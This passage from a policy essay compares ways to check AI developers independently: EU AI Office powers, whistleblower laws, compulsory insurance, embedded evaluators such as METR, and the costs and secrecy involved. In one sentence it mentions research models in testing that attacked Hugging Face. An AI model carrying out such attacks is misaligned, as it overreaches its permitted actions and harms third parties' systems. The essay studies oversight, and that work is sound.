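3. It can require the company to comply or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine for a large company is the same as for most breaches of the high-risk duties. Unlike a participant in METR's pilot, a company that dislikes the AI Office's questions cannot quietly withdraw.

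These powers have limits too. The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, so it may not cover a research model still in testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Office also needs enough experts to know what to ask for. METR gives it technical assistance, which helps, but the regulator then relies partly on an organisation that needs the companies' goodwill.

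### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a danger that no outside evaluator would think to look for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously inside the company and give those who do monthly updates on the company's response.

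SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It applies when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed suspects he lost his job for telling METR too much. If he is right, SB 53 would probably not protect what he told it. Adding approved evaluators to the list of permitted recipients would fix this without letting employees publish whatever they like.

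EU law protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online channel for them. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, it has to prove it had another reason. But EU law requires the person to reasonably believe they are reporting a breach, while California law can protect someone who reports a grave danger even if no law forbids it.

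Neither law can make employees speak up, and an engineer with $2 million in company shares may still stay silent. Whistleblowing is most useful when a regulator already has the power to follow up a report.

### Compulsory insurance

If developers had to buy insurance, an insurer would lose money when a developer was careless, so the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for bad practices and refuse to cover the worst. The developer would pay for the inspection through its premium but could not control the result.

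Insurers care only about losses they have to pay. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million because its payout is capped at $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it. Insurance works better for frequent, moderate harms, such as errors by customer-service agents.

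Whether insurers check AI systems also depends on liability. If job applicants can rarely win compensation for a discriminatory rejection, an insurer has little reason to check the hiring software.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators who visit for a few days see mainly what the company has prepared for them. Amodei's plan for new laws therefore includes evaluators who work inside the companies. METR has tried a voluntary version of this. After an Anthropic employee proposed the idea, a METR staff member worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses in the company's safeguards.

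American nuclear power plants must host inspectors employed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. The plants' owners pay fees to the regulator, but they don't choose the inspectors or set their salaries. This is the main difference from Boeing's representatives, who also worked on site every day.

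The table compares these checks:

| Check | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | What access is guaranteed? | Who can act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audit | Employer | Employer | Not specified | The city, but only if the audit or notice is missing or defective |
| METR's pilot | METR and the company agree | Donors | None beyond the agreement | The company |
| AI Act self-assessment | Provider | Provider | Not applicable | The provider, and authorities later |
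| Notified body | Usually the provider | Provider | Documents and data, sometimes the model | The body, by refusing a certificate |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | Mainly taxpayers | Documents, model and source code | The Commission |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | Nobody | Whatever the job provides | The authority that receives the report |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer | Whatever the policy requires | The insurer, through price or refusal |
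| Government inspectors on site | Regulator | Developers, through fees | Whatever the law provides | The regulator |

The AI Office and on-site government inspectors come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, because the company doesn't choose the checker or control the consequences. But the AI Office's strongest powers apply to general-purpose models. Developers mostly assess their own software for rejecting job and loan applicants, although its errors are easier to measure than those of general-purpose models.

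### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Independent checks cost more than the ones companies buy for themselves. In Gujarat the auditor's fee nearly doubled, but only because the old price was too low to pay for a real audit. Charging each AI developer a share of its revenue would avoid fixed costs that weigh heavily on small developers. Small employers that use the same hiring tool could share one audit of it, though someone would still need to check the cut-offs each employer sets.

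Companies also worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or help attackers. A stolen model or a description of its weaknesses could do great damage, but evaluators already handle confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it under a code name. Anthropic also let METR read five passages that it had removed from the public version of a risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026).

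Secrecy is a good reason to limit what evaluators publish, but a weak one for limiting what they see. The company should not make the final decision about what the public learns. A regulator or court could make it instead, as the Court of Justice requires when a company cites trade secrets to resist explaining a credit score.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Barnes writes that METR has to compete for staff with the developers it evaluates. If only three organisations can test a model properly, assigning one at random still stops a developer from picking the friendliest, but the one chosen may have no staff free. Evaluators' staff may also go easy on a developer they might later work for. Waiting periods between jobs would reduce that risk but worsen the shortage.

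Public funding for salaries and starting with hiring and credit tools, which more people know how to audit, would both help. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate without the state training new ones, so when auditors seem to lack skill, the reason may partly be that they have no incentive to use the skill they have. That is less likely with advanced AI, where even the developers' own experts disagree about how to measure the risks.
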